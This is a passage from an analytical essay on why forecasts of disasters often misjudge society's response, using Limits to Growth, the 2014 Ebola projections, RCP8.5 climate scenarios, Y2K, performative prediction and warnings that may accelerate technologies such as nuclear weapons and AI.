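The commenters offered counterexamples besides the *Titanic*. The crisis of 1914 lasted more than a month, which seemed long enough for diplomats to settle it. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, although many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. Commenters also cited the destruction of major fisheries. Schubert replied that such cases show people sleepwalking, which he had never denied. To show the opposite bias, a critic would need evidence that observers predicted action that never came. The 2008 financial crisis comes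 closest among the commenters' examples, because traders took risks assuming that central banks had learned to prevent recessions.

One commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claimed that humanity always avoids a disaster it can see coming slowly and gave Thomas Malthus's prediction of famine as an example. Another objected that Malthus had said food would run out if the population grew without limit, and that he did not think such growth was inevitable. Readers had treated a conditional forecast as a failed prediction, and they later treated the best-known computer model of global collapse in much the same way.

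### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, scientists and officials. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology they had built a computer model of the world from 1900 to 2100, with five main quantities that affected one another: population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, factories used up resources and caused pollution, which reduced harvests and shortened lives. As the best ores ran out, industry had to put more of its capital into mining, leaving less to invest elsewhere.

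In their standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that had governed the world until then. In the simulation, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then fell steeply, well before 2100. The run included some human reactions, such as families having fewer children as they became richer, but it did not include new laws against pollution or engineers continuing to find ways to do without a scarce metal.

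Meadows and colleagues tried several responses in other runs of the model. They doubled the stock of resources, cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and raised farm yields. Growth still ended in collapse, sometimes later and for a different reason. The model reached a stable state only when they also stopped the growth of population and industrial capital, and delaying those policies from 1975 to 2000 was enough to prevent it. The book was therefore a warning supported by conditional forecasts, and it said plainly that people could choose the stable state, although many readers remembered only the collapse.

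A year later, researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit replied in *Models of Doom*, edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They objected that Meadows and colleagues had entered each technical improvement as a single step, while growth went on compounding. When the Sussex researchers let resource supply and pollution control improve slightly each year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Freeman called the original model "Malthus with a computer". Jahoda, a social psychologist, complained that it left out people's ability to change what they want. Meadows and colleagues answered that improvements cost money and take time, and that nobody can count on them to continue for ever.

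The world has not collapsed, but the standard run in *The Limits to Growth* put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so the forecast could still prove right. Population growth has slowed from about 2 per cent a year to less than 1 per cent, and many countries have passed strict pollution laws. The laws are a social response to a perceived danger, but much of the other adaptation is not. A company that prospects for copper because the price has risen is looking for profit, and would do so even if nobody had ever worried about global collapse. The Sussex criticism was mainly about this ordinary adaptation, so the case is better evidence that forecasters underestimate technical progress than that they underestimate how people respond to perceived danger.

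### The Ebola projection of 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is a clearer test because the forecast covered months instead of a century. In September 2014, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. They estimated that there were 1.5 unreported cases for every reported one, and correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million.

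*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) describes a spreadsheet model that followed people from infection through an incubation period of about six days and then six days of being infectious. The researchers divided patients into three groups. Those in hospital each infected 0.02 people a day on average, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial infected 0.03, and those at home with no effective isolation infected 0.3.

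A rough calculation from these figures shows how the model worked. In the scenarios that Meltzer and colleagues tested, 10 per cent of patients started out in hospital and 8 per cent at home with precautions, which left 82 per cent without isolation. Over six infectious days the average patient then infected

6 × (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.3) ≈ 1.5 people,

so each round of infections was half as large again as the one before. If 25 per cent were in hospital and 45 per cent at home with precautions, the number fell to about 0.65 and the epidemic shrank. The headline projection simply kept the proportions where they were, with no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved.

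Meltzer and colleagues stated this condition clearly. They also wrote that the high figures would become very unlikely once governments carried out the measures they had just announced. They said it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but their headline figure was for a date almost five months ahead.

The two countries eventually reported 24,802 cases between them, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), and the total with Guinea was 28,616. The forecast of 550,000, which also counted only reported cases, was about 22 times too high. Critics often compare the total with 1.4 million instead, but that figure includes unreported cases.

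It is unclear how much of the difference between projected and reported Ebola cases was due to the response, because the results differed between the two countries. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) records that Liberia had reported 8,012 cases by 27 December 2014, against a projection of about 226,000. Sierra Leone had reported 9,409 against a projection of about 7,600, so its baseline was too low even though people were responding. Nearly all of the headline figure came from extending Liberia's growth rate.

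Liberia's weekly count also peaked in mid-September, at around 600 cases, before the CDC had published its projection and before most of the new foreign aid could have had an effect. Liberians' own precautions, which count as a social response, may explain part of this. But the model's assumptions about how the disease spread were also wrong. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, found that most models overestimated the epidemic, partly because modellers ignored clustering and changes in behaviour. Ebola spreads by close contact, and more than 70 per cent of infections can occur within families or extended families. An outbreak therefore soon runs short of people to infect in one cluster and has to reach another. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential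 in April 2014, before any large-scale intervention.

Adding a response to the model was not enough to make the forecast accurate. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites a separate Ebola forecast for Montserrado, the Liberian county that contains the capital. The modellers expected 170,000 cases at worst, and 40,000 at best with much greater efforts at control. All of Liberia reported 10,678 cases. Multiplying that number by two and a half to allow for unreported cases gives about 26,700 for the whole country, still well below the best case for one county.

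Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, defend the CDC's work. Thomas Frieden was the agency's director, and Inger Damon had helped to build the model. They point out that the CDC also forecast 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015 if people took urgent action, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred, with the upper figures allowing for under-reporting. The totals match well, and this conditional forecast was a much better guide to the outcome than the baseline. But the comparison assumes that the new measures began on 24 September, when Liberia's weekly count had already passed its peak, so the forecast may have been right about the number of cases but partly wrong about why it was not higher.

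The CDC published new baseline estimates in January 2015, again assuming no further change in interventions or behaviour. It expected 15,700 reported cases in Sierra Leone and 5,500 in Guinea by 20 March. Neither country ever reached these figures. The final counts were 14,124 and 3,814. In its *Questions and Answers* (2015), published with the update, the agency called the baseline "our best estimate as to the number of future cases". In the same week it said that planned measures should make the higher projections much less likely. Calling the baseline a best estimate was an example of the confusion Schubert describes, even though the CDC knew it had held interventions and behaviour fixed.

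### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate scientists need an estimate of future emissions to run a climate model. Nobody knows what governments will do, so they use a small set of scenarios. In 2011, researchers published one called RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. The researchers assumed no further climate policy, a fivefold rise in coal use and a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions over the century.

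RCP8.5 was a high estimate of emissions even for a world that ignored climate change. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that the scenario's designers took it from about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, and that some of the others had far lower emissions. It looked less extreme at the time than it does now, because global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Many scientists who used the scenario had little contact with the energy modellers who designed it, and came to describe it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing.

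By 2017, researchers were asking whether the world had enough recoverable coal to burn at the rate the worst-case scenario assumed. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the likely one. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the change was very substantive. The label matters a great deal, though, to anyone who reads the scenario as a forecast, because it presents an estimate near the top of a range as what will happen.

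The newest climate scenarios drop both the old high-emissions path and its assumption of a world without climate policy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says that the emissions of RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The new medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025, and the new high scenario assumes that governments repeal some of them.

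In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The new high scenario led to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100 compared with the late nineteenth century, and the new medium one to 2.9 °C. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9 °C.

The social response explains only part of the difference of about 1.7 °C between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies. Hausfather and colleagues compare today's path with the average of the published no-policy scenarios, which was about 3.5 °C. On that basis, policy and technology together account for around 0.7 °C of the difference, and the other 1.0 °C or so comes from starting with an unlikely baseline. Hausfather and colleagues stress that these are estimates, because nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy.

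Other starting points give larger effects. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors governments' policies, expected 3.6 °C of warming. In 2026, it expected 2.6 °C. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that when governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for around 4 °C. The latest United Nations figure for current policies is 2.8 °C, which would make the improvement about 1.2 °C. A fair range for the combined effect of policy and technology is therefore 0.7 to 1.2 °C.

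There is no good way to divide that amount between policy and cheaper technology. Clean energy would probably have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement. But its price depended on earlier government decisions, including American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. The 0.4 °C gap between the new medium and high scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of keeping today's policies either, because the high scenario also includes slower progress in clean technology and a different path for population and income.

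Not all of the policy came from fear of warming, either. Bell Labs did early work on solar cells in the 1950s, long before climate change was a public issue, and countries have also supported solar power for energy security and exports. As with *The Limits to Growth*, only part of what reduced the danger was a social response to it.

In May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) reject this claim as false in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*. The retirement of one emissions scenario is not evidence of how strongly the climate reacts to a given amount of carbon dioxide. Under the medium scenario, Hausfather estimates warming of between 2.2 and 3.9 °C by 2100 and a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

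### What baseline forecasts are good for

The case for baseline forecasts is that they show how much a response would reduce the risk. A minister deciding whether to pay for a response needs to know b and r, the risks without it and with it. In the example at the start, an effective response lowers the risk from 50 to 5 per cent, or by 45 percentage points. If the minister hears only the all-things-considered prediction of 23 per cent, the response will seem to lower the risk by only 18 points, because that prediction already includes a 60 per cent chance that the government will act.

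Meltzer and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of delay. If the effort to bring 70 per cent of patients into treatment units began on 23 September, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 new cases a day. If it began a month later, the peak would be 4,178. If it began on 22 November, there would be 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, with the peak still to come. An official can act on these estimates without knowing how likely other officials are to act. The UN similarly calculates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming.

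Chowell and colleagues say that any epidemic forecast more than a few weeks ahead is an evaluation of scenarios, since nobody can fully predict the interventions or how people will change their behaviour. That is a reasonable rule for epidemics, but a government still has to make some predictions. To decide how many hospital beds to build, it needs to know how many cases will probably occur after everybody else has responded.

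The defence also depends on a baseline that fairly represents the world without a response. Measuring the benefit of climate policy against RCP8.5 would have credited the policy with preventing an extra degree or so of warming that was never likely to occur. Similarly, assuming exponential growth for a disease that spreads in clusters exaggerates the benefit of treatment units. A worst case is useful for testing how bad things could get, such as when engineers decide how high to build a sea wall, but a policy's average benefit has to be measured against a likely baseline.

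Dropping the no-policy world from the climate scenarios solves part of this problem. Van Vuuren and colleagues offer the medium scenario as a benchmark for measuring stronger or weaker policies, and warn against treating it as the most likely outcome. But they give no probabilities for their scenarios, and they admit that judging what is plausible is subjective. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticized an earlier draft on this point, arguing that without a formal assessment nobody can tell how the designers chose their highest plausible scenario. The criticism is fair but limited. Without probabilities, the medium scenario could easily become the next "business as usual", which would assume that policies stay as they were in 2025 instead of assuming there are none.

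### Counting on a response that never came

Forecasters can also make the opposite error and assume that an effective response is certain. In the opening example, they would report a risk of 5 per cent. That understates the risk by 18 percentage points if the real chance of an effective response is 60 per cent, and by 36 points if it is 20 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, assuming no effective response overstates the risk by only 9 points.

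Some climate scenarios have also counted on a social response that didn't come. In SSP1-1.9, the most optimistic path in the previous set, global emissions fell rapidly from 2020, but actual emissions didn't fall. That path allowed about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. The most optimistic new path allows 310 billion, and warming still peaks at around 1.8 °C before falling towards 1.5 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that many of the old low paths no longer fit what happened after 2020. The same revision therefore removed low-emission scenarios that counted on a response, as well as high-emission scenarios that left one out.

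Forecasts based on promises have had similar trouble. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that warming would be 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries carried out their climate pledges in full. A year later the figure was 2.6 °C. According to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, a co-author of the new report attributed the change to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Forecasters had counted the American pledge as part of the response until the government formally abandoned it.

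The projected warming under current policies stayed at 2.8 °C, down from 3.1 °C in 2024. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that emissions must fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to keep to the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible. The pledges, if countries kept all of them, would cut emissions by between 11 and 15 per cent. If countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1 °C, which is 0.7 °C below the projection for current policies. That difference is as large as Hausfather and colleagues' estimate of all the progress made so far.

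Climate change should fit Schubert's argument well, because it is slow and governments have discussed it for decades. But it meets two of his conditions for sleepwalking, since voters have more immediate worries and each country gains by leaving the effort to others. The result has been a partial response, which a forecaster who allowed only for success or failure would have missed. It has been large enough to make the old worst case implausible, but too small to keep the hopeful scenarios plausible.

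The remaining hopeful scenarios depend on a response that has hardly begun. To bring warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to about eight years of emissions at the 2024 level, and store it permanently. UNEP says it is uncertain whether anyone can do this on such a scale. The scenario's 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5 °C assumes that governments make the cuts and the removal works, and UNEP has not estimated how likely either is.

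## Forecasts and warnings that change the outcome

Governments often act because of forecasts, so what forecasters publish can affect the chance of an effective response. A forecast can turn out wrong because of its own effect, when an alarming one prompts action or a reassuring one discourages it.

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy in the late 1940s. This is a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. For example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and bring it down. A self-defeating prophecy becomes false because people act on it, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed, take another route, and leave it clear. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to how people respond to one another. Depositors in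 a bank run do what they expect others to do, while drivers avoiding a jam do the opposite. A dangerous technology can produce either pattern, since a frightened government may restrain it or rush to get it before a rival does.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so prove wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

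*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year both showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. They found that if the outcome lies within fixed limits, as a probability does, and depends continuously on the published forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast will still be true after people have read it and reacted.

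A graph shows why a forecast can be accurate even when announcing it changes the risk. The horizontal axis is the announced risk and the vertical axis is the resulting risk, both from 0 to 100 per cent. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any continuous line from the left edge of the graph to the right edge starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call this meeting point a fixed point. If a forecaster announces the risk at that point, the resulting risk will be the same.

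Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody announces any danger, and the risk falls steadily as the announced probability, p, rises:

risk = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p).

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 50 per cent if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that risk by 0.4 points. A scientist who published an estimate of 50 per cent would be wrong, because publication would lower the risk to 30 per cent. A published forecast p matches the resulting risk only if p = 0.5 − 0.4p, which gives p ≈ 0.36, or about 36 per cent.

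Suppose that society does nothing until the announced risk reaches 30 per cent, and then takes action that cuts the risk from 50 to 5 per cent. No public forecast can match the risk that results from it, because a forecast below 30 per cent leaves the risk at 50 per cent, and a forecast of 30 per cent or more reduces it to 5 per cent.

| Announced risk | Resulting risk if people respond gradually | Resulting risk if they act only from 30 per cent |
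|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 5% |
| 36% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a similar example from the Covid pandemic. If forecasters predict many infections, officials impose social distancing and few people are infected, but if they predict few, officials do nothing and many people are infected. This is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

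It is unclear how often real societies jump like this. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the 1954 results rarely apply because social reactions are rarely smooth. A parliament, for example, either passes a law or doesn't. A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argued instead that jumps are unusual when the forecast is a probability or a quantity such as degrees of warming.

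I think the commenter's case gets stronger once the threshold itself is uncertain.

Suppose nobody knows exactly what level of announced risk will prompt politicians to act, and the chance of action rises evenly from zero at 20 per cent to certainty at 40 per cent instead of jumping at a single threshold. A forecast of about 29 per cent then matches the risk that results from announcing it, because it gives a 46 per cent chance of action, which brings the overall risk to 29 per cent.

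Finding the consistent forecast is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters would have to know, among other things, how far the public will believe them. If people in the gradual example reacted half as strongly, the consistent forecast would be 42 per cent instead of 36. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 results refute Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but they are little practical help in forecasting a disaster that has never happened.

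### Learning by trial and error

A forecaster who makes thousands of predictions can learn from how people react to them. Computer scientists study this as performative prediction, a field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner date to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. For example, a company trains a model, people react to its predictions, and the company retrains the model on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model as long as people don't react too strongly.

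The gradual example settles in the same way. The forecaster publishes 50 per cent and the risk falls to 30, publishes 30 and the risk rises to 38, and after a few more rounds arrives at 36. With the steep slope, a consistent forecast of 29 per cent exists, but the forecaster never reaches it by revising. Publishing 50 per cent guarantees action, which lowers the risk to 5 per cent, and publishing that new figure guarantees inaction, which raises the risk back to 50.

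Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a forecaster can reduce errors either by learning more about the world or by steering it towards an outcome that is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can sometimes reward a forecast that isn't consistent. The gradual example is one of these cases under the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the announced probability and the result, counted as 1 for a disaster and 0 for none. The expected penalty is

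0.5 − 1.4p + 1.8p²,

which is lowest at p ≈ 0.39. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore announce 39 per cent, although the risk would then be 34. One who cared only about preventing the disaster would announce 100 per cent and cut the risk to 10, provided that people went on believing such forecasts.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a prediction directly. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) deals with cases where the outcome depends on both a person's characteristics and the prediction made about them. A bank with many loan applicants could compare similar people who received different predictions. Nobody can do this with a single worldwide disaster, so the evidence has to come from differences between places, organisations or machines. The Year 2000 problem offers more such differences than most averted disasters.

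### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail at the same time. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, said afterwards that without the previous two years of work, the world as people knew it would have ended.

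The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Martyn Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they rest on poor evidence. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, is the best-informed defender of the spending.

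His strongest evidence comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. These tests showed in advance what unrepaired machines would do.

Some systems failed anyway. Thomas lists fifteen reactor shutdowns, power cuts in Hawaii and a video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In England, hospital software miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results. The total number of failures is unknown, because companies and governments had little reason to report them.

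Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had advised organisations before 2000 to repair their critical systems and fix the rest only if they failed. His main evidence is that countries, schools and small firms that did little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year, but Italy had little trouble.

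Italy did more to prepare for Y2K than sceptics often suggest. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of Italy's coordinating body. Thomas cites estimates of 1999 spending that come to $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Late starters also got more for their money, because automated tools eventually cut the cost of repairs from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few cents, and suppliers had already fixed much of the equipment they sold abroad.

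Quiggin reasonably replies that if waiting was so cheap and safe, Australia should have waited too. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools and the suppliers' repairs. He also rejects the argument that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, on the grounds that the bug should have been worst in countries with old machines.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, estimated in 1998 that the millennium bug had about a 5 per cent chance of causing serious national disruption in Britain and a 20 per cent chance of causing no measurable economic damage. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, then reported on an inventory of systems across more than 150 university departments, institutes and colleges. None of the bugs found so far would have seriously disrupted the university's work if staff had ignored them until January 2000. If an electronic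 door lock was going to fail, for instance, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. He published this three weeks before the new year, so he was not judging with hindsight. The university did depend on manufacturers to repair its most expensive equipment, and its experience is weaker evidence about banks or power companies.

Forecasters had also misjudged the hardware. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. The original estimate was at least two thousand times too high, and no repair programme explains the difference.

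The clock tests support Schubert's view of Y2K for large organisations, where repairs probably prevented serious and expensive failures. The evidence that society narrowly avoided collapse is weak. According to Chris Barton in the *New Zealand Herald*, the market research company International Data Corporation put the overspending at $70 billion. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion it estimated was spent worldwide, and a much milder verdict than Quiggin's.

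### Scoring a forecast of a disaster that didn't happen

Suppose an alarmist estimates a country's risk of serious failure at 50 per cent without repairs and 5 per cent with them, while a sceptic estimates 5 per cent and 1 per cent. The country makes the repairs and has no serious failure. The alarmist gave this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 99 per cent, so it is little help in deciding whose estimates were better.

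A quiet new year in a country that made no repairs is much better evidence. The alarmist gave it a 50 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 95 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by almost two to one. Five such countries would favour the sceptic by about 25 to one if their results were independent. The true figure is lower because the countries used the same suppliers and benefited from the same repairs made elsewhere.

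Failures expected before the main date can also help test a forecast. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35 per cent of year 2000 computer failures to occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in 2000. Quiggin saw no critical failures in 1999 and concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. That conclusion is too strong, because organisations had been repairing their most important systems all along. But the lack of critical failures in 1999 should have lowered everybody's estimate.

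Few people had a reason to look for such evidence. Quiggin observes that a manager who recommended less work risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, while one who recommended too much could credit the repairs for the lack of trouble. Neither Australia nor the United States carried out a serious study of costs and benefits afterwards. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that everyone had claimed victory and hardly anybody had changed their mind.

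### Warnings that speed up a technology

People who warn about a powerful technology also advertise its power. Suppose that rival governments race to develop it only if the announced risk is above 30 per cent, and that the actual risk is 10 per cent without a race and 60 per cent with one. A forecast of either 10 or 60 per cent would then be correct if announced. A scientist who announces 60 per cent will be right, but will also have set off the race that adds 50 percentage points to the risk.

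The usual historical example is Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, who first responded in October 1939 by setting up a small committee with $6,000 for research. The full-scale American programme began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The British work also began with a warning, from the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who feared that Germany might build a bomb. There is strong evidence that fear of a German bomb drove the Allied programmes, but much weaker evidence that Szilard's letter was decisive. Germany never came close to building one. Physicists in several countries understood the importance of nuclear fission by 1939, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, though perhaps not by 1945.

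Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, similarly argues that people who warned of human extinction from AI helped create the leading AI companies by persuading founders and investors that extremely powerful AI was possible. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by an institute that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up to study the danger. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing safety concerns.

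Landau-Taylor is a hostile critic, but these connections make it plausible that the warnings influenced who founded the companies, who paid for them and when. The connections don't show that the founders would otherwise have stayed out of AI, which also offered money and interesting research. Anthropic is the clearest case of safety as a motive, but its founders were already building advanced AI at OpenAI. It is even harder to show that the warnings sped up the whole field, because Google and many universities were working on AI anyway, and cheaper computing would have attracted others. Still, the addition of another well-funded competitor may have made everyone work faster.

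Landau-Taylor recalls asking leading campaigners in 2013 whether their warnings might speed up the research, and says they accepted that this was entirely plausible. If his memory is accurate, acceleration was a foreseeable risk, but we can't infer from his account how large the effect was.

### What conditional forecasts solve

In the example with a threshold of 30 per cent, no single public forecast could be right. But a forecaster could announce "50 per cent if the government does nothing, and 5 per cent if it acts", which stays true whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that this solution works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it names.

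People's responses to a warning can also cause harm. In early 1999, Anderson worried that talk of Y2K disruption would lead patients, doctors and hospitals to stockpile medicines, causing a shortage even if the computers worked. Britain had 370,000 people who depended on insulin, much of it from factories in Denmark and the United States. A forecast conditional only on computer repairs would have missed that danger. Similarly, a warning about a weapon has to cover the possibility that rivals will start building it as well as the possibility that they will ban it.

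Scoring can also tempt forecasters to exaggerate, because if a government acts, the forecast of what would happen without action is never tested. Suppose action would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would prefer the government to act, because the outcome would then be much easier to predict. Exaggerating the danger of doing nothing would make action more likely and would not hurt the forecaster's score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a known remedy, in which the decision-maker sometimes picks an action at random so that every forecast has a chance of being tested, but no responsible government would leave a possible catastrophe alone for that purpose. The paper proposes making several forecasters compete, so that each gains only at the others' expense.

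It is less certain whether conditional forecasts lose persuasive force. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists leave society's response out of their forecasts because they fear weakening the concern that drives it. A conditional forecast puts a comforting number beside the frightening one, and readers may assume that other people will do the work. This is plausible, but neither the essay nor the mathematical work measures how much less people do when they hear both numbers.

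Blunt predictions can make people less likely to believe later warnings. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) worried that wrong forecasts lead people to dismiss reliable ones. Thomas thought that some exaggeration of the Year 2000 problem had been necessary to get attention, but complained that people now cite it as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

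## What makes societies act on a danger, and how long it takes

An accurate warning will fail, even if everybody believes it, if people act only after the damage is done. A forecaster estimating the chance of an effective response therefore has to ask whether and how quickly people would act.

The delay has four parts. After the first usable sign of a danger, experts take time to agree on what it means, and the public or officials take time to notice. Somebody then has to choose a measure, and the measure takes time to work. The response lag, L, is the total:

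L = time to agree + time to notice + time to choose + time to take effect.

The window, W, is the time between the first usable sign of danger and irreversible harm. A response is in time only if the total time it takes, L, is less than W. Suppose experts need six years to agree, politicians need two years to notice and one to pass a law, and the law needs three years to take effect. The response then takes 12 years. If the harm becomes irreversible after ten years, the response is two years late. Passing the law overnight would save only one year, but halving the time experts need to agree would save three, so the response would take effect a year before the harm became irreversible.

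Nobody knows L or W in advance, so a forecaster needs the probability that L is less than W. That probability is an upper limit on q, the chance of an effective response, because a measure can arrive in time and still fail. The model is a simplification, because officials sometimes act before experts agree, and many harms build up gradually, so a late response still protects people who have not yet been hurt. Deciding whether a sign was "usable" also takes judgement. A sign is usable if somebody could reasonably have acted on it with the knowledge of the time, but hindsight makes old signs look clearer than they were.

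### How a danger gets attention

Political scientists have mostly studied the second and third steps. A focusing event is a sudden calamity that makes citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem and often demand a solution. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He argues that public outrage at the damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock over American oil pollution law.

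Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, but that the effect depends heavily on the type of event and on who is organised to use it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare report that his model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes involve more politics. Witnesses at congressional earthquake hearings discussed a federal programme for reducing the damage, while hurricane hearings were mostly about relief.

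More attention does not reliably lead to better policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries over eight years. Neither the number of natural disasters nor their deaths, economic losses and numbers of people affected generally predicted improvements in policies to reduce disaster risk. The result is an average, so a few events may still have changed a great deal, and it may not apply to new technologies, which are less familiar than floods and storms. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a warning event will produce a remedy, and the famous cases are weak evidence that one will, because they are famous partly for the response that followed.

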